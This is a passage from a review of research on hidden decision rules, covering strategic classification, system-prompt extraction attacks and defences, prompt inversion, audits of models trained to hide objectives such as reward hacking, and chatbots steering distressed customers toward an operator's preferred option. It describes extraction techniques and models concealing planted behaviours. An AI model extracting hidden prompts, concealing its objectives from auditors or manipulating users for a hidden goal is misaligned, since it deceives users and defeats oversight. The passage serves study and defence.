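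The talented applicants now pay 6 for a job they would have got anyway, which fits the finding by Wang and colleagues that applicants aren't always better off when a firm discloses its rule. If the course cost everyone 12, nobody would take it, and the employer would have given up its only useful signal and gained nothing. In this kind of model, an employer does better to keep its rule secret when its hidden signal is reliable and applicants have no worthwhile way to prove themselves. Disclosure is better when it can push talented people into improvements that others can't afford.

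The model covers only gaming and improvement. It leaves out other reasons for secrecy, including privacy and competition, according to a summary by Carnegie Mellon University.

### Revealing part of the rule

A firm can also reveal part of its rule. *Bayesian Strategic Classification* (Cohen, Sharifi-Malvajerdi and colleagues, 2024) models a firm that announces a set of possible rules, which must include the real one. For example, a lender might say that it doesn't consider collateral. Applicants start with shared beliefs about how likely each rule is, drop the ones the announcement excludes, and weigh their chance of passing against the cost of changing their features.

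In one of their examples, scores are spread evenly from 0 to 2, and people at 1.9 or above are qualified. Applicants lose 1 unit of utility for each point they add to their score and gain 1 unit if they pass. If the firm has to disclose its threshold, its best choice is 2. Everyone who starts at 1 or above can reach that without a net loss, so the firm wrongly accepts 45% of applicants.

Suppose the firm says only that its threshold is either 1.8 or 2, and applicants think there is a 90% chance that it is 1.8. Going from 1.8 to 2 means moving up by 0.2 to improve their chances by only 10 percentage points, so it isn't worth it. People who start at 1.9 or above need to move up by at most 0.1 to reach 2, so they do. The firm is really using 2, and it gets every case right.

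The example supports secrecy more than partial disclosure. Applicants already believed that the threshold was either 1.8 or 2, so the firm would have done just as well by saying nothing. The announcement would be useful if applicants also thought there was a 50% chance that the threshold was 1, leaving 45% for 1.8 and 5% for 2. If the firm then said nothing, qualified people between 1.9 and 1.95 would no longer find it worthwhile to go up to 2, and would fail. Ruling out 1 would make it worthwhile again, so they would pass, and it wouldn't help anyone unqualified.

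Partial disclosure beats full disclosure in this example partly because scores can't go above 2. If the firm could publish a threshold of 2.9, everyone at 1.9 or above would reach it and nobody else would, so full disclosure would work perfectly too. Many real scores, such as exam marks or the share of bills paid on time, also have a ceiling.

The example also works only if applicants keep believing something that is probably false. Those who start between 0.9 and 1.8, 45% of the total, make the effort to reach 1.8 and then fail. If they can apply again or talk to one another, they will soon work out that the threshold is 2, and the firm will go back to wrongly accepting 45% of applicants. This kind of secrecy works best when people get one attempt and can't compare results.

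*Ambiguous Strategic Classification* (Hikri and Rosenfeld, 2026) studies applicants who prepare for the worst case, changing their features only if it is worth the effort to satisfy every rule the firm says it might use. For example, an employer might announce that a coding interview will test either problem-solving or algorithms, without saying which. Candidates who know only one have to learn the other, and some will decide that this takes too much effort.

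Being vague about a threshold achieves little with such people. If the firm in the first worked example said its threshold was between 1.6 and 2, they would all aim for 2, just as if it had announced 2. Hikri and Rosenfeld prove that this kind of vagueness can't raise the highest accuracy a firm could reach, though it can discourage some people from gaming.

Vagueness about how much each feature counts can raise a firm's accuracy. On artificial data, a firm limited to linear rules, which add up points, got 88.4% of cases right with full disclosure, 94.5% when it named two possible rules, and 99.2% when it named three. With two features, a linear rule separates accepted from refused cases with a straight line. Applicants who have to satisfy three such rules at once face a boundary with corners, which can separate people in ways no single line could. However, Hikri and Rosenfeld built this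 dataset from three linear rules, which suits their method. A firm that could publish a more complicated rule might not need the vagueness.

A firm also has to design the vagueness together with the rule. Using US employment data and simulated responses, Hikri and Rosenfeld trained some rules for full disclosure and made them vague afterwards. As they made these rules vaguer, accuracy fell quickly to 50%, no better than a coin toss on this data. Rules trained to be vague from the start became more accurate as the permitted vagueness increased, and then levelled off. Ghalme and colleagues' prepared firm, which also designs a rule for people who know it and then withholds information from them, fails in a similar way.

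The model includes a regulator that limits how vague a firm can be. Without one, a firm could say it uses either a certain rule or its opposite. Nobody could satisfy both, so cautious applicants would learn nothing useful and leave their features unchanged.

Lenders sometimes tell borrowers their chance of approval without revealing the rule behind it. Wang (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning Economics*, models two competing lenders that can offer borrowers this estimate before they apply. Borrowers do best when both lenders offer it and worst when neither does. But competition can weaken a lender's reason to offer it, especially when the lenders' predictions are accurate. One lender may disclose while the other doesn't so that they compete less directly. Wang finds that forcing both to disclose wouldn't necessarily make borrowers better off.

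### Rules that keep changing

The models so far treat the rule as fixed, but firms revise their rules as they learn from mistakes. Shao, Xie and Yang (2025), in *Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?*, study a firm that judges applicants one at a time and can change its rule after each. If the firm hides its current rule, applicants respond to an average of its past rules, weighted towards recent ones. Applicants are in a similar position when a university publishes only last year's cut-off scores.

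Shao and colleagues compare the most mistakes a firm could make before settling on a good rule, with and without disclosure. In some cases, secrecy multiplies this number by about 1/(1 − γ), where a rule's weight is multiplied by γ with each step into the past. If γ is 0.9, secrecy multiplies the number by about 10. In other cases, the multiplier is about k, the largest number of different starting points from which applicants can end up with the same features.

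Secrecy does this damage by making mistakes harder to learn from. If the rule is public, people who can't pass have no reason to change anything, so the firm sees their true features when it refuses them. If it is secret, people who rely on an old rule may change their features and still fail. The firm then sees only the changed features, which could have come from any of k starting points.

These are worst-case results, and they assume that some rule would get every case right, so a typical firm may lose much less. But they are evidence against changing a secret rule often to stay ahead of applicants. Applicants would keep preparing for old rules, and the firm would have to learn its next rule from features already changed to suit those old rules.

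## Experiments that ask AI systems for their hidden instructions

The last two sections treated systems as returning only decisions or scores. A chatbot also writes sentences, so people can ask it for its instructions. *Effective Prompt Extraction from Language Models* (Zhang, Carlini and Ippolito, 2023) reports an early controlled test of how often this works. Users had already posted what they said were the secret prompts of products such as Bing Chat, but outsiders could rarely check them against the real text. Zhang and colleagues therefore wrote or collected the secret prompts themselves and gave them to 11 models.

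They wrote five short requests for the hidden text and had GPT-4 paraphrase them into 100 more. Sending the whole set to GPT-4 to recover one prompt cost less than a dollar. They counted a prompt as approximately recovered if the best reply contained at least 90% of its tokens in the right order. By this measure, the attack recovered 68% of prompts from the most resistant model and 95% from the least resistant. It recovered 86% from GPT-4, and in 63% of cases the reply contained every sentence word for word.

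Nobody had told these models to keep their prompts secret. Bing Chat's prompt did include that instruction. A request for the prompt in English failed, but the same request in Japanese succeeded. Claude 3 Sonnet's reply closely matched a version of its prompt that Anthropic's Amanda Askell had made public, except that the reply lacked three sentences and had one extra. Requests in several languages produced the same differences, so Zhang and colleagues thought Anthropic had probably edited the prompt after Askell shared it.

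A larger survey covered custom GPTs, which are versions of ChatGPT that outside developers set up with their own instructions and list in OpenAI's store. In *A Large-Scale Empirical Analysis of Custom GPTs' Vulnerabilities in the OpenAI Ecosystem*, Ogundoyin, Ikram and colleagues (2025) randomly sampled the store and found 14,904 apps that still worked. They sampled only 200 apps from each of two large categories, so their category counts add up to about 4,650 apps tested for leaks. About 93% of those disclosed their instructions, ranging by category from 89% of image generators to 95% of programming helpers.

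That survey doesn't measure how well secrecy works for developers who want it, because it includes many others who may never have tried to hide anything. Only an app's creator could confirm that the disclosed text was correct.

### A random code in 363 models

*Eight in Ten LLMs Leak System-Prompt Secrets* avoids the second problem by hiding something that no model could make up. A team at the University of Campinas in Brazil gave every model the same system prompt, which contained a random code of 16 letters and digits and an instruction never to reveal it in any form, including translations, riddles and games. An attack succeeded only if the exact code appeared in a reply. With 62¹⁶ (about 5 × 10²⁸) possible codes, a correct guess was practically impossible.

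The 363 models were nearly all those on OpenRouter that took and returned text. OpenRouter is a service that sells access to models from many companies. The models ranged from the newest ones from the big laboratories to small ones for role-play. The attacker was an AI agent built on DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, which a researcher steered much of the time.

Testing of each model ended as soon as it leaked the code. Ready-made techniques extracted the code from 234 models, 116 of them through a single request for a translation. The agent later worked alone for about five and a half hours and obtained the code from another 59. In total, 296 models, or 82%, leaked it.

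Of the 67 that didn't leak, the team discarded 17 that it couldn't test because they produced only audio, had gone offline or required an age check. Without these, the share that leaked rises to 86%. The other 50, which the team lists as pending, answered normally but never revealed the code. The researcher and the agent held some 2,700 further conversations with the hardest models and obtained one more code.

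Many of the newest models are among the 50 pending ones, including Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Astra, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Grok 4.7. Their predecessors Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Grok 4.5 leaked. This looks like uneven progress, since GPT-5 didn't leak the code but the later GPT-5.1 did, and the pending list also contains Hermes 3 405B, an old open model whose smaller version leaked. "Pending" means only that these particular attacks failed.

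A leak is also weaker evidence than it may seem, because the team stopped at the first success. Suppose a model reveals its code in one conversation out of 200. Someone who tries 200 times has a 63% chance of getting it at least once, and the study would then count that model the same as one that leaks every time. The difference matters a lot to a shop that wants to know how many of its customers will see its refund instructions, but hardly at all if the secret is a database password, since one leak is enough to compromise it.

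The order of the attacks limits other comparisons. French accounts for 119 of the successes, but the team tried it first, when the models that were easiest to attack were still in the pool. The prompt also didn't include the code's purpose. A model might guard the code more carefully if it were labeled as the key to a customer database, or less carefully if it were one unremarkable line among fifty.

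One of the 50 may leak indirectly. The team compared how Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.6-Pro refused different requests and how it handled three-character fragments, and found behaviour that could let an outsider test guesses without the model stating the code. If the model's replies reliably separated right fragments from wrong ones, an attacker could recover the code piece by piece in at most about 240,000 guesses, because there are 62³ possible three-character fragments and each further character takes no more than 62 tries.

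### An agent that learns which questions work

In *Just Ask*, Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) tried to extract real prompts rather than a planted code. They first asked Anthropic's Claude Code to show its system prompt, and it did. Its subagents, the specialised helpers it directs, initially refused to show theirs. When the researchers told Claude Code to try a more deliberate strategy, it persuaded the subagents to disclose their prompts too.

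Zheng and colleagues then built an agent to do this systematically. It has 28 techniques, half of them single requests and half of them conversations that build up over several turns. The list is fixed. What improves is the agent's choice from it, which it makes separately for each target by calculating

score(s) = r̄ₛ + √2 · √(ln N / nₛ),

where r̄ₛ is the success rate of technique s so far, nₛ is the number of times the agent has used it, and N is the number of attempts in total. The second term favours techniques the agent has rarely tried. Suppose that after 12 attempts, one technique has worked six times out of ten and another once out of two. The first scores 1.30 and the second 2.08, so the agent gives the second another chance.

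The study covers 41 models from many companies, plus Claude Code's main agent and four subagents, for a total of 46 prompts. The project's public gallery, JustAsk's *Your system prompt was never a secret* (2026), lists 45. Zheng and colleagues report success with all 41 models. In 33 cases, asking the model once to reflect on its own guidelines was enough.

What they mean by success is that a model's answers agreed with one another. They turned each answer into a list of 3,072 numbers that represents its meaning, called an embedding, and compared two answers A and B by the angle between their lists:

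sim(A, B) = (e_A · e_B) / (‖e_A‖ ‖e_B‖).

A score of 1 means the two lists point the same way. The researchers compared answers to the same technique, then answers to different techniques, and required an average score of at least 0.7. At a threshold of 0.85, the success rate would have been 46%.

Vague answers agree easily, and most of these answers were vague. By the researchers' grading, only Grok supplied actual prompt text. Another 29% of the answers contained specific rules, and 68% gave little more than the model's name and general principles such as being helpful and avoiding harm. Almost any chat model would describe itself in those terms every time, whatever its system prompt contained. "100% success" therefore doesn't mean that the agent recovered 41 hidden prompts.

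### Invented prompts

An extracted prompt may be made up. The usual test, which Willison applied to ChatGPT's study mode, is to compare several extractions, since a model that makes up a prompt will often produce a different one next time. Zhang and colleagues trained a small model on 16,000 extractions from prompts they knew, to estimate from the agreement between extractions whether a given one was genuine. For most of the models they examined, more than 90% of the extractions that the small model rated very likely genuine were in fact genuine. Zheng and colleagues planted their own prompts and also found that agreement between answers tracked accuracy, with a correlation of 0.94.

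But a model can be consistently wrong. Eleven of the 41 models claimed at least once that another company had made them, probably because they had learned from the output of other companies' models. Six never named the right company, however the agent asked. A refund chatbot could also be consistently wrong about its limit. If refund limits of $100 are common in its training data, it might give that figure to every customer who asks, so matching answers would not show that its limit is $100. Customers would learn more by submitting a claim for $150.

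The better evidence for *Just Ask* comes from comparing its results with known text. The agent's version of Grok's prompt scored 0.89 against the one xAI publishes. Its version of one Claude Code subagent's prompt scored 0.94 against text that programmers had recovered from the package users install. In March 2026, a file left in that package exposed Claude Code's source code. *Just Ask* reports an 85–95% match between that code and its January extractions.

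The results in that range differ considerably in usefulness. One extraction missed only one forbidden command, while another missed two whole sections and about 40% of the detailed rules on coding style. A reader could learn an assistant's general character from either, but a specific condition they were looking for might be in a missing section.

### Measuring a recovered prompt

Li, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting System Prompt of LLM Services in Complex (Agentic) Settings*, judge a recovered prompt on three measures. Fidelity is how closely the copy resembles the original. Functionality is how similarly a model behaves when it runs on the copy. Adversarial utility is how much the copy helps with a later attack, such as hijacking the system to do a different task.

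Fidelity is the easiest to compute but also the easiest to get wrong. In one example, the true prompt tells an agent to open the user's calendar, identify upcoming meetings and write a summary. One candidate says the agent must refuse to do each of these things. Another correctly paraphrases the prompt, telling the agent to retrieve future appointments and give a short overview. On BLEU, a standard measure that counts shared runs of words, the candidate with the opposite meaning scores 59 out of 100 and the faithful paraphrase scores 3. On ROUGE-L, which is based on the longest sequence of words that both texts contain in the same order, they score 84 and 27.

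The false version would even pass the 90% test that Zhang and colleagues used, because it keeps 20 of the original's 21 words in order and only adds to them. This weakness probably had little effect on their results, because a model repeating its prompt seldom inserts "refuse" into every clause. The risk is greater when an attacker's software reconstructs the prompt from hints.

Li and colleagues prefer to compare the meaning of whole sentences, using embeddings, and to count how many of the original's key terms appear in the copy. These measures score the paraphrase more fairly, but neither can reliably show whether an acceptance rule was copied correctly. The text with the opposite meaning still mentions the calendar, the meetings and the summary, so it would score well on key terms. A copy of the shop's prompt that wrongly gave the refund limit as $2,000 would score well on all of these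 measures, even though the limit was the one thing the customer wanted to know.

Functionality is closer to what matters here. For a refund chatbot, the test would be whether the copy pays and refuses the same claims as the original, but the result depends on which claims the tester tries. Claims of $20 and $5,000 would not expose the copy with the wrong limit, because both versions pay the first and refuse the second. Only a claim between the two limits, such as one for $500, would show the difference.

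### Longer prompts and agents that show only actions

Li and colleagues mainly argue that existing attacks get weaker as products become more complicated. They assembled 150 prompts at five levels of complexity.

| Level | What the prompt contains | Approximate length in tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A role to play | 100 |
| 2 | A role, plus an output format or tools | 250 |
| 3 | A role, a format, tools and multi-step logic | 500 |
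| 4 | Everything in level 3, plus defences against extraction | 600 |
| 5 | Real prompts from commercial products | 4,000 or more |

A simple existing attack on GPT-4o, a model from 2024, gradually lost fidelity from level 1 to level 5 on every measure used. Length is only one possible reason, because level 4 adds defences and level 5 changes where the prompts come from. The attack also did worse in a separate test where the attacker saw only the model's final answer, without its reasoning or tool calls. Similarly, copying a model takes more queries when the service hides its scores.

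Their own method starts from a template of the parts that system prompts usually have and fills them in one at a time. After each reply, it works out what is still missing and writes the next question to get it. It stops when replies contain few new words. It starts over when replies keep adding new words even though the questions stay much the same, because the model is then probably inventing material.

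On the 150 chatbot prompts, the copies scored 0.75 for similarity of meaning and contained 31% of the key terms on average. The best earlier method scored 0.63 and contained 20%. Functionality improved by only 2.3 percentage points. Most of a chatbot's behaviour comes from the underlying model, so even a poor copy of the prompt produces fairly similar answers.

The difference was greater with six agents that operate a phone, a browser or a desktop computer. These agents act instead of chatting, so the researchers put their requests on a web page, and the agents leaked their prompts by typing text. Earlier methods usually recovered none of the key terms. The new method recovered 77% from one phone agent but 4% from a web agent whose prompt was full of long tool descriptions. Li and colleagues report average gains over earlier methods of 12.2% in fidelity, 34.3% in functionality and 30.5% in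 usefulness to an attacker.

The experiment provides some evidence that a stolen prompt helps attackers. An attempt to hijack the chatbot worked 13% of the time without a recovered prompt and 77% of the time with one, but the researchers also worded the attack differently in the two cases. Copies recovered by one weak method contained almost none of the key terms, yet attacks using them still worked 41% of the time, so the new wording may explain much of the increase. The gap between 41% and 77% is better evidence that the content of the copy matters, because both attacks used the same wording.

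### Defences

The easiest defence to add is a line in the prompt that tells the model not to disclose it. Sahu, Samanta and Soosahabi (2026), in *Evaluation and Hardening of LLM System Instructions Against Extraction via Encoding Attacks*, show that its effect can be narrow. They selected 46 system prompts whose contents models refused to reveal when asked directly, then asked seven models to output the same material in another format. When they asked for one common type of configuration file, 50% to 96% of attempts produced a leak, depending on the model. They counted any fragment or paraphrase as a leak.

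The researchers then had a reasoning model rewrite each secrecy instruction as a set of explicit rules. These rules covered partial disclosure and took priority over the user's requests. The table compares the results with those of other defences.

| Defence | Tested on | What the test measured | Without | With |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-line request not to share | Four leading models of late 2025 (Zheng and colleagues) | Similarity to the true prompt | 0.72 | 0.68 |
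| List of known attacks in the prompt | The same four models | Similarity to the true prompt | 0.72 | 0.59 |
| Explicit ban on disclosure | GPT-4o (Li and colleagues) | Similarity to the true prompt | 0.81 | 0.73 |
| Explicit ban on disclosure | GPT-4o | Key terms recovered | 50% | 15% |
| Rewritten secrecy rules | Gemini 2.5 Flash (Sahu and colleagues) | Leaks in one file format | 61% | 4% |
| Rewritten secrecy rules | GPT-4.1-mini | Leaks in one file format | 96% | 63% |
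| Output filter, ordinary attack | GPT-4 (Zhang and colleagues) | Prompts recovered | 86% | 0% |
| Output filter, adapted attack | Llama 2 70B | Prompts recovered | 95% | 72% |

Zheng and colleagues conclude from the 6% fall they measured that simple instructions offer little protection. The rows for GPT-4o suggest that their measure may miss part of the effect, because a ban on disclosure reduced similarity by about a tenth but removed most of the key terms. A model that describes its purpose vaguely, without details, will still produce text that resembles its prompt. The problem is worse in Zheng and colleagues' test because they built the "true" prompts from their earlier extractions, which were mostly general principles, so a model could get a fairly high similarity score without disclosing anything.

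However, the attacks on GPT-4o were not designed to get around a ban, and a determined attacker would adapt them. Sahu and colleagues found that adding a single word to a request could change its success rate substantially. Their rewritten rules were also much less effective on some models than on others, so a developer can't assume that wording that works on one model will work on another.

Developers can go beyond wording and train a model on conflicting instructions so that it learns to rank the operator's text above the user's. According to *Eight in Ten LLMs Leak System-Prompt Secrets*, Wallace and colleagues showed in 2024 that this makes models more robust. Labelling the system prompt isn't enough on its own, since GPT-4 and the Llama 2 chat models received it in a marked section of their input in 2023 and still leaked it. Training on conflicting instructions may be one reason why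 so many recent models kept the random code secret. However, the Campinas team measured leaks without testing defences, and the companies changed much else between models.

An output filter doesn't depend on the model's judgement. Zhang and colleagues tested one that returned nothing whenever a reply shared five consecutive tokens with the prompt. It completely stopped their ordinary attack on GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and one smaller model. They then asked models to disguise the prompt in a way that the filter wouldn't recognise but the attacker could reverse. Alpaca, a weak model, couldn't follow such requests, so the filter still worked. Llama 2 70B could, and the attack extracted most of its prompts. This type of filter therefore becomes less effective as models get better at following instructions. A stricter filter could look for the prompt's meaning instead of its words, but it could also block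 answers that customers need, such as a refund chatbot's explanation of refunds.

The most reliable defence is to keep secrets out of the prompt. *Eight in Ten LLMs Leak System-Prompt Secrets* quotes guidance from OWASP, which warns that a system prompt "should not be considered a secret" and lists passwords, access keys and database connection details among the things to leave out. The application can store these and use them when the model calls a tool. The model then never sees them, so no filter or training is needed to stop it revealing them. Ogundoyin and colleagues give developers of custom GPTs the same advice.

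Likewise, if the shop moves the refund limit into code that returns only "paid" or "sent to staff", no questioning can get the model to disclose the limit, because the number is never in the model's input.

### What a silent model protects

Suppose the shop runs its chatbot on one of the 50 models that never revealed the random code, and that this model never recites its prompt either. The shop has then protected the prompt's wording, which a competitor might have copied, and any password left in the prompt. It has also protected clauses that almost no request triggers, such as an exception for one supplier's products.

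Other experiments recover hidden instructions from ordinary answers, without asking for them. Even if the model won't disclose the $200 limit, a customer who can choose the claim amounts needs only ten claims to find it. Withholding the limit mainly hides it from a customer with a single broken kettle, who could have learned it by asking and has no other claims to test it with.

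## Experiments that infer hidden instructions from ordinary answers

A model that never recites its prompt still follows it, so its ordinary answers contain evidence of what the prompt says. If a refund chatbot's prompt tells it to be brief and cheerful, anyone who talks to it will notice both traits. If the prompt also sets a $200 refund limit, the limit affects its answers only when someone asks for a refund, and each answer reveals only whether that request was approved.

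### Training a second model to guess the prompt

Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov (2024) automated this kind of inference in *Extracting Prompts by Inverting LLM Outputs*, using a method called output2prompt. They trained a second language model to read a chatbot's answers and write the prompt that probably produced them.

For training, they needed many prompts whose text they knew. They collected the names and descriptions of 26,000 custom GPTs and had GPT-3.5 write a system prompt of about 200 tokens for each. They then ran GPT-3.5 with each prompt and asked it for 64 short answers: 16 sentences describing itself, 16 questions a user could ask it, 16 situations where it would be useful, and 16 sentences comparing it with ChatGPT.

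The second model is small, with 222 million parameters, and learned from 25,000 of these sets. Its encoder turns each answer into numbers, reading the answers separately because comparing them all with one another would take far more memory. Its decoder then draws on all 64 results to write a prompt, one token at a time. Training adjusts the parameters θ to increase

p(x | y₁, …, y₆₄; θ),

the probability that the model gives to the true prompt x when it sees the answers y₁ to y₆₄. This took four hours on one graphics processor. To attack a new chatbot, someone needs only its answers to the same four requests.

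These requests contain nothing that would trigger a filter for extraction attempts, but a customer asking about a broken kettle wouldn't write them. A chatbot that describes itself in 16 sentences is more or less summarising its instructions, so the test is easier than inferring a prompt from ordinary customer conversations.

On 1,000 prompts held back from training, the guesses scored 98.1 out of 100 for similarity of meaning, measured with embeddings, but only 36.8 on BLEU, which compares wording. GPT-4o rated 99% of the guesses as likely to produce similar outputs to the originals. On 29 real prompts from OpenAI's store, similarity fell to 89.9, BLEU to 6.4 and the share GPT-4o rated as likely to produce similar outputs to 65.5%. Extra training on 50 other real prompts didn't help. GPT-3.5 had written all the original training prompts, and human developers probably write less predictably.

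Even a similarity score of 89.9 is less impressive than it sounds, because in another test a set of poor extractions, with a BLEU score of 11, still got 85.8. The similarity score also barely falls when detail is missing. The second model had learned to write about 200 tokens, so it returned about 204 for prompts that averaged 433, and 173 for prompts that averaged 108. It must have left a lot out of the long prompts and padded the short ones, yet similarity stayed above 97 for both.

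### Wording, gist and the deciding condition

Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov describe a prompt that their method, output2prompt, would get wrong. The prompt tells a chatbot to act as a historical analyst, but to switch to a futuristic technologist if the user enters the word "CHANGE". If nobody enters the word, all 64 answers come from the historical analyst, and output2prompt recovers only the instructions for that role.

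A better method couldn't fix this. Let x be the shop's prompt with its $200 limit, x′ the same prompt with a $300 limit, and y all the answers that someone has collected. By Bayes' rule,

p(x | y) / p(x′ | y) = [p(y | x) / p(y | x′)] · [p(x) / p(x′)].

If nobody has asked for a refund between $200 and $300, and the limit affects nothing else the chatbot writes, the answers are equally likely under both prompts. The first fraction on the right is then 1, so the answers don't change the odds between the two limits. A guesser can only choose the limit that is more common in other shops.

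Ye, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *An Invariant Latent Space Perspective on Language Model Inversion*, also acknowledge that different prompts can produce the same answer. Someone who sees the answer "2" can't tell whether the question was 1 + 1 or 3 − 1. In their method, Inv²A, a small encoder converts the collected answers into numbers that the target model can take in place of text, and the target model uses them to write a guess at the original prompt. Only the encoder needs training, so the method matches earlier results with 20 to 30% of the data.

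Inv²A was tested on 500 artificial system prompts for Llama 2, using eight answers per prompt. GPT-4o approved 94.2% of its guesses, compared with 79.2% for output2prompt. Inv²A reproduced two of the prompts (0.4%) word for word, and output2prompt reproduced none. Both methods recover a prompt's gist far better than its wording. None of these scores measures whether a guess contains the condition that decides a case.

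Inv²A also needs the target model's weights, the trained numbers that define it, so a customer could use it only against a shop that runs an openly available model. Operators have few good defences against it. In tests on users' prompts, making the answers more random reduced recovery only moderately. Adding noise inside the model reduced it more, but even a relatively balanced setting lowered the quality of the model's ordinary output by about 8%.

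Attackers who see more than text can recover more of the wording. Nazir, Finlayson and colleagues (2025), in *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions*, use the probabilities a model assigns to every possible next token, recorded over many steps of an answer. Doubling the number of steps from 16 to 32 raised recovery by 5 to 27 points. Skapars, Manino and colleagues (2025), in *GPT, But Backwards*, used access to the model's internals to recover inputs of up to 17 tokens exactly, about the length of a one-line refund rule. They write that no existing method reliably recovers exact inputs from output text alone. *PTP* (2026) presents a method that aims for near-exact reconstruction from a single text response, whereas output2prompt uses about 64.

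### Investigators looking for a secret

Inversion works from the answers an attacker already has, but an investigator who suspects something can also ask follow-up questions. Several experiments test how much this helps. Researchers train a secret into a model, train the model to deny it, and see whether someone who doesn't know the secret can find it.

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues asked four human teams to examine a model whose hidden aim was reward hacking, or scoring well without doing what the scoring is meant to encourage. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three teams found this aim. It also cites a similar exercise by Taylor and colleagues, in which investigators who could see only inputs and outputs failed to identify models that were deliberately underperforming.

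In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025), Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues trained three kinds of model to keep secrets. The first gives hints about a secret word, such as "gold", without ever using it. The second follows an encoded instruction in its prompt, for example to reply in Polish. The third answers personal questions as if it knows whether the user is a man or a woman, but denies knowing. A smaller AI model, acting as the auditor, then tried to guess the secret from one exchange, sometimes with the help of an additional tool.

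The best tool was prefilling, which forces a reply to start with chosen words, such as "My secret is:", and lets the model continue. With it, the auditor guessed the encoded instruction and the user's gender over 90% of the time, but was less successful with the secret word. Tools that read the model's internal activity also helped, but less. Someone typing into a shop's chat window can't use any of these tools, but might still find hidden instructions. The auditor saw only one exchange, and Cywiński and colleagues concede that a person or a capable model might have uncovered the secrets through a longer ordinary conversation.

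*AuditBench* allows those longer conversations. Sheshadri and colleagues built 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. They trained some versions on example conversations and others on documents describing the behaviour, then trained all of them to resist confessing. An investigator agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, questioned each version and made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. It succeeded if any guess was right. The table gives its success rate with chat alone and with some of the additional tools.

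| What the investigator could use | Hidden behaviour found |
|---|---|
| Chat only | 35.5% |
| Chat, and summaries of 50 automated test conversations | 30.9% |
| Chat, and many replies with forced openings | 51.6% |
| Chat, and many user messages written by the model itself | 53.2% |
| Chat, and many continuations of plain text | 58.0% |
| Chat, and changes to the model's internals meant to make it honest | 22.3% |

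The three best tools don't look inside the model, but they need more control over its input than a customer has. Access to the internals helped little. On the models that were easiest to audit, the tools that used it raised the success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on average. On models with stronger training against confessing, they lowered it by almost four percentage points. Changing the internals to promote honesty often made models admit to faults they didn't have, which sent the investigator after false leads. On the hardest models, which had learned from example conversations and had the stronger training, no tool beat plain chat by more than 2.1 percentage points.

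A real customer would probably do worse than the 35.5%, because the investigator knew there was something to find and its "chat only" access let it write its own system prompts. But a more capable model might find more than Claude Haiku 4.5 did.

The average also hides large differences between behaviours. With chat alone, the agent reliably identified models that always flattered the user, tried to form an emotional bond or promoted themselves. It rarely caught a model that gave only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers and treated everyone else normally. When a model expressed scepticism about AI regulation only when discussing specific laws, the agent found this in one of 16 runs.

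Better guesses about the trigger solved both cases. When the investigator agent had the model write users' messages, the model wrote as users who claimed to work for Anthropic. The agent followed this lead and found the favouritism in 29 of 32 runs. For the model that was sceptical of regulation, generating many replies with forced openings raised the number of successful runs from 1 to 15 out of 16. An outsider who has only a chat window must guess the trigger without this help.

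Some conditional behaviours were easy to find. One set of models withheld information when a user might harm animals, and the agent identified this in 60 of 64 runs by chat alone, perhaps because investigators tend to try moral questions early. How easily a behaviour is found depends on how often its condition comes up in the conversations people have with the model. Investigators can also mislabel an obvious trait. Another set of models became more enthusiastic as a conversation went on, and investigators who had summaries describing exactly that mistook it for sycophancy.

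### When the model explains itself

Sometimes a model's output reveals a hidden criterion in passing. *How to train your model organism* (2026) describes an audit of models with biases planted in their answers to clinical questions. The auditing agent's success depended heavily on the type of bias. It identified racial bias most often, then gender bias, then age bias.

Without access to the models' internals, the agent did better on models that mentioned the bias more often in their written reasoning (a correlation of 0.79). Customers who see only the final reply from a shop's chatbot don't have this clue, so they have to infer a bias by comparing outcomes across many similar cases.

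### Tracing a push back to the operator

A hidden instruction can also be a sales goal. *The Customer Never Sees the Goal* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes an airline customer who is very short of money and asks whether to take a $420 refund or a $150 voucher. With no goal in its prompt, the assistant recommended the refund 20 times out of 20. After the operator told it to promote the voucher, it recommended the voucher and gave the customer's lack of money as a reason.

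The study tested 15 models in 540 such situations, each time giving the model a goal that went against its usual advice. All the models followed these goals except GPT-6.1-sol, which did so in at most 2.1% of replies. Across the nine openly available models, 13.9% of replies pushed the operator's option when the model had no such goal, and 54.1% did when it had one.

Because of that 13.9%, someone who sees only one conversation can't be sure whether a reply in favour of the voucher comes from a hidden goal or from a model that happens to favour vouchers. Jiang and colleagues trained detectors to tell the two apart. They scored each detector by how often it ranked a random goal-driven push above a random push written without a goal, so guessing would score 50%. When operators told their assistants to hide the goal, detectors trained only on openly stated goals scored 53%. Training them on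 several styles of instruction raised the score to 84%.

Recognising manipulation was easier than finding its source. Detectors trained for this task, given only the reply, were 79% accurate at identifying pushes that exploited a customer's distress or other circumstances they had disclosed. AI judges without that training averaged at most 62%.

Jiang and colleagues could be sure of the goal's effect because they had also asked each model the same questions without it. A customer can't remove the airline's prompt, but one who knows which model the airline uses can approximate this comparison by asking that model the same question outside the airline's service.

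### Whether ordinary users notice

Most people who use a chatbot aren't investigating it. In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (2025), participants discussed decisions with a neutral adviser or one of two manipulative ones. In the financial tasks, 13.2% of those who used one manipulative adviser and 28.9% of those who used the other mentioned signs of an ulterior motive. Nobody who used the neutral adviser did. In the emotional tasks, the figures were 8.1% and 9.7%, compared with 2.5% for the neutral adviser, a difference that could be due to chance. These figures probably underestimate how many people were suspicious, because the researchers didn't ask about ulterior motives and some participants may not have mentioned their suspicions. But more than three-quarters of participants in every group found their adviser helpful.

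In *AI Watchdog* (Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues, 2026), 150 participants planned a trip and researched a work presentation with a chatbot, and they could report any manipulation they noticed. The chatbot followed a script of manipulative moves, such as flattery and favouring a brand. 80% of participants flagged none of these moves, even though most had help from a program that taught them about manipulation beforehand or warned them when it occurred.

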